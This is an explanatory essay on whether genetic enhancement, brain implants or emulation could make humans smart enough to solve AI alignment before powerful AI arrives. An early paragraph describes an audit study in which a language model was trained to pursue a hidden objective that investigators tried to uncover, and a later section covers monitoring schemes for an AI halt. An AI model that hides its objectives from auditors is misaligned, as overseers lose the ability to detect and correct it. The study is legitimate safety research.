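Researchers could test judgement on slow, poorly defined problems by using problems that others have already solved. For example, a team recently tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and succeeded with about half. A trial could show people the original papers and ask how likely each was to hold up. To get closer to real research, it could give them the notes and data that scientists had early in an obscure old dispute, let them choose which experiments to ask about, and score how soon they abandoned the wrong theory. Participants should commit to a view early, since the aim is to test whether they can give up their own ideas.

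Alignment researchers have already run an experiment that could be adapted to test such training. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. The experiment tested methods of inspection rather than the investigators' judgement. To test training, organizers could teach some teams to look for evidence against their favourite explanation and give other teams an equally long course on something else. They could also include some models with no hidden objective, to see which teams report one anyway. Each team would state how confident it was, so the organizers could calculate a Brier score.

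No published trial seems to have tested judgement training this way. Detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each group, or several times as many if they worked in teams and each team received a single score. Few working alignment researchers could spare the time, so most participants would have to be students. Even then, the models would contain only faults somebody had thought to plant, and a superintelligence might have others that nobody has imagined.

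## Genetic enhancement, brain implants and brain emulation

Brain exercises, stimulants and courses in judgement have at best made people slightly better at thinking. Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect this to change. In his *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that nobody can see or understand human thinking well enough to improve it the way programmers improve software. When a method of thinking works for one person, others can't inspect it, copy it exactly or find out why it fails for them.

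Researchers can get round this by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test scores to find which genetic variants go with higher scores, without knowing how any of the variants work. Benson-Tilsen calls this copying nature's work. He says genes explain over 70 per cent of IQ differences. Twin studies suggest about 60 to 80 per cent, but studies that measure DNA directly have so far found less, perhaps 33 to 40 per cent. A genetic change of one standard deviation would shift IQ by about 13 points if his figure is right, but by about 9 if the lower estimates are.

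Enthusiasts use the name "Algernon's law" for the objection that evolution would already have made any improvement without drawbacks. The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story, whose enhanced intelligence fades. In addition to Bostrom and Ord's answers, Benson-Tilsen points out that evolution can't remove slightly harmful mutations as fast as they arise, so everybody carries many of them.

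### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods that people can already buy. A couple has several embryos made by in vitro fertilization (IVF), and a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each. A computer then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which is a prediction that adds up many small genetic effects. The couple has the embryo with the best score implanted.

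The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

gain in IQ points = (expected best of *n* draws) × (correlation between score and IQ) × 15 ÷ √2

The first term is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve will be. The correlation allows for the score's inaccuracy, and 15 converts the result to IQ points. The formula divides by √2 because the embryos are siblings. Siblings' scores have half the variance of unrelated people's, so their standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2.

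With ten embryos, the highest-scoring one should be about 1.54 standard deviations above average. If the score correlates with IQ at 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 15 ÷ 1.41, or about 4.9 points. The table gives the gain for other cases.

| Embryos | Expected best (SD) | Gain if correlation is 0.2 | Gain if correlation is 0.3 | Gain if correlation is 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
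| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 15.5 |

A more accurate genetic score helps much more than extra embryos. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain, and no couple could produce 1,000 with today's methods.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked this kind of calculation by simulation. They took the DNA of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random as imaginary parents, and worked out what embryos each pair might have had. The best genetic score then available explained only about 4 per cent of the differences in IQ, a correlation of about 0.2. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points on average. Choosing from five, the number of usable embryos in a typical round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

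An individual couple isn't guaranteed the average gain. In one of the team's examples, a much better score raises the expected IQ of an average couple's child from 100 to 106, but the child still has about a one in four chance of having an IQ below 100. The team also studied 28 real families with about ten adult children each. Height is easier to predict than IQ, yet the child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

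The formula can also overstate the gain if the correlation comes from unrelated people. Among them, a score partly reflects ancestry and the parents' genes. A child whose parents have genes that favour learning may do well because the house is full of books. This helps the score predict differences between strangers, but not between embryos that would grow up in the same house. In 2022 Alexander Young and his colleagues separated the effects of a person's own genes from these other influences in *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects*. For cognitive ability, these direct effects had a correlation of only 0.49 with the effects that ordinary studies estimate.

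In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites a large study of siblings which implies that even an ideal polygenic score of the usual kind could explain only 14 per cent of the differences in IQ within families. That would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. He notes that one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart typically differ by 8 points.

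Companies promise more. In 2025 two start-ups, Nucleus and Herasight, began offering predictions of embryos' intelligence, and Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 points. The company's researchers have since tested their score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings. It correlated with test results at 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 within families, a much smaller drop than critics expected. The researchers then argued that the British test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, is a poor measure of intelligence, and that random errors in a test make any prediction look less accurate than it is. Correcting for this raised the correlation within families to about 0.45. By the formula, that gives a gain of 5.6 points for five embryos and about 9 for twenty.

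The correction is reasonable in principle, but it would also raise Gusev's limit, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. If the tests behind his 14 per cent were equally unreliable, the true figure would be about 23 per cent and the limit about 8 points. Herasight treats the details of its score as a trade secret, so outsiders can't fully verify the result. Its researchers repeated their analysis with a score built from public data, which supports the method but not the size of the company's claim. The score also works less well for people without European ancestry. Its effect was about two thirds as large among African American children.

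Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If this advertised figure is the gap between the best and the worst, the gain over a random embryo would be about 7 points, since the average lies halfway between them.

A seven-point gain would still be about twice the best estimate for any training method, and it would last for life. But it would be of little use to the alignment plan, because exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional children. If 60 per cent of the differences in IQ are genetic, two parents with IQs of 145 would have children who average about 127. Selection would raise that to 134, so the child would probably still be less intelligent than either parent.

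Selecting for intelligence may also bring unwanted traits. Carmi Lab warns that the genetic tendency towards a higher IQ overlaps with risks for anorexia and autism. Herasight's researchers found no sign of extra autistic traits in American children with high scores, but such surveys can't rule out rarer problems. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that professional medical organizations have called the start-ups' promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found that differences in breast cancer risk between a couple's embryos were usually modest. It does not recommend polygenic screening for routinely choosing embryos.

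### Selecting repeatedly

Selection could achieve much more if scientists repeated it many times before anyone was born. They would grow cells in a dish, make them go through meiosis (the division that shuffles chromosomes to make eggs and sperm), pick the resulting cells with the best scores, combine them and start again. Each round would take weeks or months instead of a human generation. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 IQ points.

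Benson-Tilsen favours this and similar approaches, such as assembling a genome from the best individual chromosomes. He supposes repeated selection could raise the polygenic score by ten standard deviations. If the score explains 12 per cent of the differences in IQ, its correlation with IQ is a little over one third, so IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. He guesses this would cost roughly $100,000 and take a few months, once researchers can induce meiosis in cells that will keep growing in culture.

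A gain of fifty points would give an average embryo an expected IQ of 150. Reaching his target of seven standard deviations from the same starting point would require raising the score by about 20 standard deviations. The calculation also assumes the score stays equally accurate throughout. It probably wouldn't, because most of the variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that matter, and repeated shuffling separates the two.

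To produce a healthy baby, eggs and sperm need the right chemical marks as well as good DNA. These marks control which genes an embryo switches on, and many of them are missing or wrong in cells grown in a dish. Benson-Tilsen calls correcting them the main bottleneck and says nobody fully understands how to do it. The first children would then need about two decades to grow up.

### Editing embryos

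Editing would change the DNA directly. Supporters claim that several hundred edits could produce someone more intelligent than anyone now alive. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, has made this kind of argument since 2014.

Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, each with a better and a worse version that are equally common and equally important. Everyone has two copies of each place, so the average person has 10,000 better versions out of 20,000. Like the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses, this count has a standard deviation of about 71. Changing 71 worse versions into better ones would therefore raise a person by one genetic standard deviation, and changing 500 would raise them by seven. If genes account for 60 per cent of the differences in IQ, 500 changes would add about 82 points. An embryo that would have grown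 into somebody with an IQ of 120 would instead reach about 200.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on scientists knowing which 500 changes to make. Genetic studies usually identify a stretch of DNA containing dozens of variants that are inherited together, and only one or two of them may affect the brain. This isn't a problem for embryo selection, because a child inherits the whole stretch, but editing the wrong variant would achieve nothing or do harm. Many variants also affect several traits, so a few hundred changes that each raise intelligence slightly could together do serious damage to other traits.

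Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up so far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Animal breeding offers some encouragement, because it shows that selection can push a trait well past its old limits. Chickens bred for meat in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as those of the 1950s. But the modern birds are prone to heart and leg problems. Farmers saw what was going wrong over many generations, while someone who made 500 edits at once would get no such warning.

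Geneticists have had a similar argument about disease. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of conditions such as heart disease, and predicted that editing many variants at once would become feasible within three decades. Other scientists replied in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Disease is probably the easier case, since some variants have large, well-understood effects on it.

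Gene-editing tools have improved. The original form of CRISPR, the best-known editing system, cuts both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to repair them, which can delete long sections or lose a whole chromosome. Newer versions called base editors and prime editors change the DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported that base editing had worked precisely in human embryos. Brown (2026) writes in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* that the method avoided the chromosome damage of earlier attempts. But the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, points out in *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* that the team also found new ways editing can harm embryos or stop them developing.

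Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes another problem, mosaicism. Editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look perfect while the rest of the embryo is full of mistakes. The article also cites a study of prime editing in ordinary body cells that reduced unwanted changes to fewer than one in 500 edits. That is excellent for repairing one gene, but with 500 edits, an error rate of one in 500 means an average of one mistake per cell and only about a 37 per cent chance of none.

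Estimates of how soon this could happen vary widely, partly because people are estimating different things. Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in 2025 that with enough money somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who has since become an adviser to the start-up Preventive, thought the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy said it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. None of these estimates is for an embryo with hundreds of edits for intelligence.

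### Editing adult brains

Editing genes in adult brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In December 2023 GeneSmith, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, argued that many of the genes that influence intelligence stay active in adult brains, so changing them should still have some effect. Under his proposal, a patient would receive tiny particles carrying the editing machinery, together with guide molecules for hundreds of sites in the genome. The people most worried about AI could use the treatment themselves.

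The main difficulty is delivery. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, which almost never divide, so an edit to one cell doesn't spread to others. An edit in a newly fertilized egg, by contrast, passes to every cell in the body. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, makes the same comparison in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* and describes reaching hundreds of billions of cells in an adult as difficult.

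The blood–brain barrier also keeps most large particles out of the brain. Viruses can carry small amounts of genetic material past it, but the immune system may attack them. In 2022 a 27-year-old man died from an immune reaction to the virus used in a CRISPR treatment for muscular dystrophy. Doctors have had more success with the liver, which readily takes up such particles. A team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by changing one letter of DNA in his liver cells. GeneSmith's plan needs hundreds of changes in the brain, which is much harder to reach.

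Even perfect delivery might not do much, because some of the relevant genes act before birth or in childhood, while the brain is forming its connections. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adults is a gain of two or three standard deviations, which would raise a researcher's IQ from 145 to between 175 and 190. This is a guess about the best case, and no trial has raised a healthy adult's intelligence in this way.

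Benson-Tilsen discusses two other ways to change adult brains. Doctors might use signalling molecules to restore a childlike ability to learn, or transplant more than 100 million new nerve cells. He says he hasn't looked into the signalling idea enough to know whether it makes sense. Restoring that ability could also disrupt what the person already knows or cause mental illness. Transplants would require risky surgery, and the new cells would have to form useful connections with the old ones.

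### Implants and linked brains

Brain implants already help some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. Electrodes record nerve cell activity, and software converts it into the intended movement or speech. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had fitted its device in about 20 people by early 2026. That January, Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, raised about $250 million to develop interfaces that use ultrasound and molecules instead of electrodes.

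Brain implants restore lost abilities, and a healthy person would gain little from them. The best users control a cursor at around ten bits per second, while ordinary speech conveys about 39. Faster typing wouldn't solve alignment. To improve thinking, a computer would have to do something useful with the brain's signals and send back a result the brain could use. Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody knows how to write such a program.

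He is more interested in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because nerve cells already organize themselves around new connections. About half of the human brain is white matter, the insulated fibres that link distant regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. This suggests that long-distance communication matters for intelligence and that humans evolved more of it despite the large amount of tissue it requires. Wires carry signals much faster than nerve fibres and take up less room, so artificial links between regions might make a person smarter.

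The obstacle for brain implants is the number of connections. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, whereas about 200 million fibres join the two halves of the brain. Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect would take more than a million connections, while existing implants have fewer than 10,000.

Inserting electrodes also kills nerve cells, currently more than the electrodes record. Losing even a few million of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells would matter, because the lost cells would all be in the areas the surgeon was trying to improve. Electrodes also don't carry the chemical signals that pass backwards across natural connections, and the brain may need these signals for learning.

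Benson-Tilsen thinks linking two people's brains is worth trying because it might need only a hundredth as many connections. Two linked researchers could perhaps share a half-formed idea before either could put it into words. But they would still be two people of ordinary intelligence, and he sees no clear reason to expect them to be much better at philosophical problems. Experts at a 2023 workshop similarly judged that the most useful brain technologies would be the less feasible ones.

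### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would use a simulated copy of a brain instead of surgery. The copy could try out changes and undo the ones that failed. Scientists would first have to map the brain's cells and connections.

Brain mapping has progressed quickly. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells. In October 2024 a collaboration published a map of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 cells, and in April 2025 another team described a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with more than 500 million connections. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many cells as the fly's. When Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, they produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 1.7 billion terabytes.

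More storage and faster microscopes could eventually deal with that, but a wiring diagram doesn't show how the cells behave. For decades after the worm's map appeared, nobody could turn it into a simulation that acted like the worm, partly because the map didn't show how strong each connection was. A simplified simulation based on the fly's wiring has done better, correctly predicting many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming.

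Thinking also depends on slower changes inside cells. According to Benson-Tilsen, scientists partly understand what happens in a nerve cell within a second, but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds. He considers these slower processes necessary for the kind of thinking that matters here. A brain emulation without them might respond sensibly for a moment but never learn anything.

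He regards emulation as riskier than the other methods, partly because the copy's values might drift. A half-finished emulation could also teach AI developers how to build a powerful mind that is nothing like a person. And an emulation would not be limited by the size of a human skull, since its owners could add more hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares have both mentioned uploading as a way to make humans smarter, so the plan's supporters disagree about one of its main options.

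### Who is paying for it

Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a small non-profit that promotes genetic engineering of future children. In June 2025 it held a meeting of about 100 scientists, investors, entrepreneurs and prospective parents at Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley that the LessWrong community uses, and scheduled a second for June 2026. Benson-Tilsen told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world", and that he hopes a more intelligent next generation will have a better chance of preventing this.

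The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held a grant round for human enhancement in 2026 and expected to give $2 million to $4 million. Benson-Tilsen was one of the people recommending projects. Because he prefers strong methods, he was looking for work that could lead to geniuses. The money might pay for several laboratory projects, but it is tiny compared with what companies are raising.

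Most embryo-editing companies talk about disease. KQED reports that Preventive has backing from Altman's family office and Brian Armstrong, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Harrington says it won't try to create a baby until research shows the method is safe. Cathy Tie co-founded a rival, Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Her next company, Origin Genomics, aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

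Bootstrap Bio is more open about intelligence. On its website, it asks why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". Berry went further in his talk, claiming that editing embryos is useful only for enhancement. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can nearly always have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. One analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples for whom this would not work. If Berry is right, the medical market is too small to support these companies for long, and they will have a strong reason to move towards enhancement.

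Nucleus has ties to both businesses. It sells embryo screening, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* lists intelligence among the traits the company offers to predict. One of its executives co-authored Egli's study, and the company plans to fund the next stage of his research.

### What the law allows

Screening embryos for intelligence is legal in the United States, where no federal law limits which traits parents may consider. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved.

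Most rich countries treat editing much more strictly. Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit the creation of gene-edited children, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Briefly Noted*. In the United States, Congress has attached a paragraph of about 100 words to its spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A separate rule denies federal money to research on human embryos, so private donors and companies have to pay for it.

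Congress must renew the ban each year, so it could lapse without being repealed. NPR (2025) reported that some observers expected a change because the Trump administration favours both deregulation and IVF. Companies could also work abroad. A founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. Patents may be harder to get around, because the Broad Institute, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids companies to use them on embryos meant for pregnancy.

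The best-known case of someone ignoring the rules is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. According to Scientific American, he spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. No one has reported health problems in the twins, but three children are far too few, especially at such a young age, to show that the method is safe, as some people concluded.

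### Safety, consent and fairness

The safety objection is stronger for enhancement than for treating disease. A couple who can't otherwise have a healthy child of their own may reasonably accept some risk. A child edited to be cleverer would probably have been healthy without the procedure, so the parents and doctors would have caused any injury. The child may also pass the injury on if it affects their eggs or sperm. Supporters reply that they want to wait until the technology is safe, but some child has to be edited first, and the long-term effects of hundreds of edits would take a lifetime to observe.

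An embryo can't consent to genetic enhancement, which Benson-Tilsen lists as a real disadvantage compared with treating adults. He answers that parents could also choose variants that make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. Others point out that nobody consents to the genes they are born with. These are fair points about ordinary parenthood, but the alignment plan would create children partly in the hope that they would solve a particular problem. A child with an IQ of 200 might prefer to do something else, such as play the cello, and would have every right to do so.

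Critics also fear that the rich would buy permanent advantages for their descendants. The three professional societies warned that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution. The Berkeley Genomics Project says it wants the technology to be accessible to everyone, and Harrington once estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Low prices would reduce the inequality but might increase the pressure to use the technology. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use editing reluctantly, because other people are doing so or because society treats certain children badly. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, similarly accuses the screening companies of pressing parents to make their children compete from the start of life.

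The history of eugenics makes many people suspicious of any attempt to breed for intelligence. In the early twentieth century, governments sterilized people they considered unfit, and the Nazis murdered people they considered unfit. Today's advocates say their approach is different because they want to leave the choice to parents. That difference is important, but it doesn't determine which ideas will influence the parents. Several people who attended the 2025 meeting told Undark that a blogger known for promoting race science was also there.

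The public is less hostile than these objections might suggest. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 1,467 Americans in which 61 per cent were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Asked in general terms, people preferred screening for disease, but when they had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Opinions about gene editing depend heavily on the question. In a 2020 survey of 20 countries, a majority in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

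## Whether there is time, and whether AI could do the work instead

Even if every government allowed genetic enhancement tomorrow, the enhanced children would still have to grow up. A very gifted student might begin serious research at about 22, an age that a child born in 2028 will reach in 2050. Embryo selection, the method on sale today, would give that child only a few extra IQ points. Methods that might make someone much smarter than von Neumann are still laboratory projects, and nobody knows how long they will take to develop. The table has one row where development takes ten years from the end of 2026 and another where it takes twenty. It then adds ten years for the work on alignment itself.

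| Method | First births or treatments | Ready for research | After ten years' work on alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embryo selection | 2028 | 2050 | 2060 |
| Strong genetic method, if it takes ten years to develop | 2037 | 2059 | 2069 |
| Strong genetic method, if it takes twenty years to develop | 2047 | 2069 | 2079 |
| Neurofeedback against rationalizing | Unknown, as nobody has built a detector | Unknown | Unknown |
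| Gene editing in adults, implants or emulation | Unknown, as none has made a healthy adult smarter | Unknown | Unknown |

People who expect AI soon tend to prefer methods that work on adults, since adults don't have to grow up first. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a fast adult method would be better than his own genetic work, and says he would probably switch if somebody launched an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades as well. Geneticists can learn from the many people already born with different genes, but somebody testing a brain implant has to operate on a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for a single result, which practice at the tests may have inflated. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it makes people better at philosophy. If a method needed six rounds of redesign at three years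 each, it would arrive at the end of 2044, only about five years before the child born in 2028 was ready.

### When forecasters expect powerful AI

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published one of the forecasts with the shortest timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

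Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that help from AI explained about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive forecast.

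That is a lot to base on one estimate about one company. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Its different extrapolations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. METR published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To count, an AI system had to be on the market and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.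 The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance before 2100. Assuming it happened by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039 and a three in four chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' chances by 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance that such AI will exist by the time the child born in 2028 is 11, 40 per cent by 22 and 60 per cent by 37. On this slower forecast, the child has about an even chance of finishing ten years' work on alignment in time, but would be only slightly cleverer than otherwise. Children who had a strong method would probably be too late, because even the first of them would not finish that work until about 2069. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, all of these children would be decades too late.

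The two groups forecast slightly different things. AI could take over AI research some time before a product outperforms professionals in every office job at an acceptable price. But this explains only part of the gap between their forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues also think AI may well automate all white-collar work before 2028.

There is some reason to think the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate of the speed-up. That estimate has changed other people's minds too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano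 now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He adds that many sceptics remain.

### The argument for starting slow work anyway

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if dangerous AI comes within 15 years, but he thinks people are far too confident that it will. In his view, current models got most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out. They need far more examples than a person to learn something, and they are poor at thinking of good new concepts. AI speeds up programming, but he doesn't believe programming is what holds back the most important research.

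Evidence from the autumn of 2026 weakens this argument. METR's estimate suggests that AI is speeding up research by more than he expected. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is hard to describe as copying, though it doesn't prove that AI can do the same outside mathematics.

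His other argument holds even if AI will probably come soon. Suppose dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already. Humanity then has a 12.9 per cent chance (0.95⁴⁰) of getting through 40 years and a 7.7 per cent chance of getting through 50. Work that makes the world safe after 40 years instead of 50 therefore raises the chance of survival by about 5 percentage points. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, the gain is about 1 point.

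At higher rates the gain nearly disappears. If the yearly chance of AI arriving is 30 per cent, it will more likely than not arrive within two years, and the gain is less than one in a million. But few people should be certain of the rate. Someone who thinks 30 per cent is four times as likely as 5 per cent should still expect a gain of about 1 point, nearly all of it from the slower case. The value of slow work therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks it is that AI will arrive late, and hardly at all on the most likely date.

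These calculations assume that smarter people would make the world safe and that work today could bring this forward by ten years. If each assumption has only a one in five chance of being true, the 5 points fall to 0.2. That is still a lot when eight billion lives are at stake and the field of human enhancement receives only a few million dollars in charitable funding.

Benson-Tilsen also calls the neglect of slow work a collective mistake. Each donor or researcher sensibly picks whatever seems most urgent without checking what others have picked, so work that might matter in 30 years gets almost no money or researchers. He asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third trying to speed up human intelligence amplification. He regrets not having started ten years earlier. Neglect is a good reason to expand a small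 field, but it doesn't make the plan likely to succeed, and he doesn't say it does.

### A halt lasting decades

MIRI proposes halting AI development to allow enough time. *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Enhanced researchers might need decades, and in a race, a company that stopped to make sure its design was safe would lose to one that didn't.

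*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's version of a halt, which might last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any new AI training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody would be allowed to train a model like it from scratch. People could keep using existing AI.

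The coalition would also ban research into better training methods, since these would let developers build more capable AI within the same limit. To check for cheating, governments would track down AI chips, move them into monitored data centres and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not yet exist. They also warn that further advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

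The pauses announced or proposed in late 2026 are far shorter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days.

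A six-week delay in training sets dangerous AI back by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the setback at two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study the waiting periods. The table compares these measures with the time the plan needs.

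| Measure | Estimated time gained |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 37 days before superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days before superintelligence |
| The United States stops alone | About six months before a Chinese company catches up |
| The United States and China stop, but other countries don't | Probably a couple of years |
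| Time until a child born in 2028 turns 22 | About 23 years |

Amodei isn't trying to delay AI by decades, so it would be unfair to judge his measures by the last row. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. He has suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that would take many years, and that the US lead over China is far too short to allow it without an international deal. Augmentation is unnecessary if Amodei is right, but there might at least be time to begin it if Lifland is.

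A long halt also has drawbacks. In a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's agreement, one critic said that similar agreements had often broken down when he and others acted them out in war games. The agreement would have to last through many changes of government over 23 years. The critic also feared that banning AI research would slow alignment research, because people could not study and use more capable models. Still, he was sympathetic to pausing until augmentation or uploading worked.

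A halt long enough for children to grow up would also give today's researchers, and the students who follow them, an extra 23 years, so part of any benefit would come from the time itself. Augmentation could be credited only with solving problems that ordinary people could not have solved by 2050. Yudkowsky is unusual in thinking that 30 to 50 years of ordinary work would not be enough.

### Trying to keep pace with AI

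Some people want to enhance humans so quickly that AI never overtakes them. In *Plan A*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Michael Florea argues that alignment, regulation and every other way of making AI safe would give humanity a few more decades at best. He says humans can survive indefinitely only if they always remain smarter than machines. His goal, which he calls "Intelligence Dominance Velocity", is for biological intelligence to grow faster than AI for ever. He thinks a combination of enhancements could raise human mental abilities about a thousandfold.

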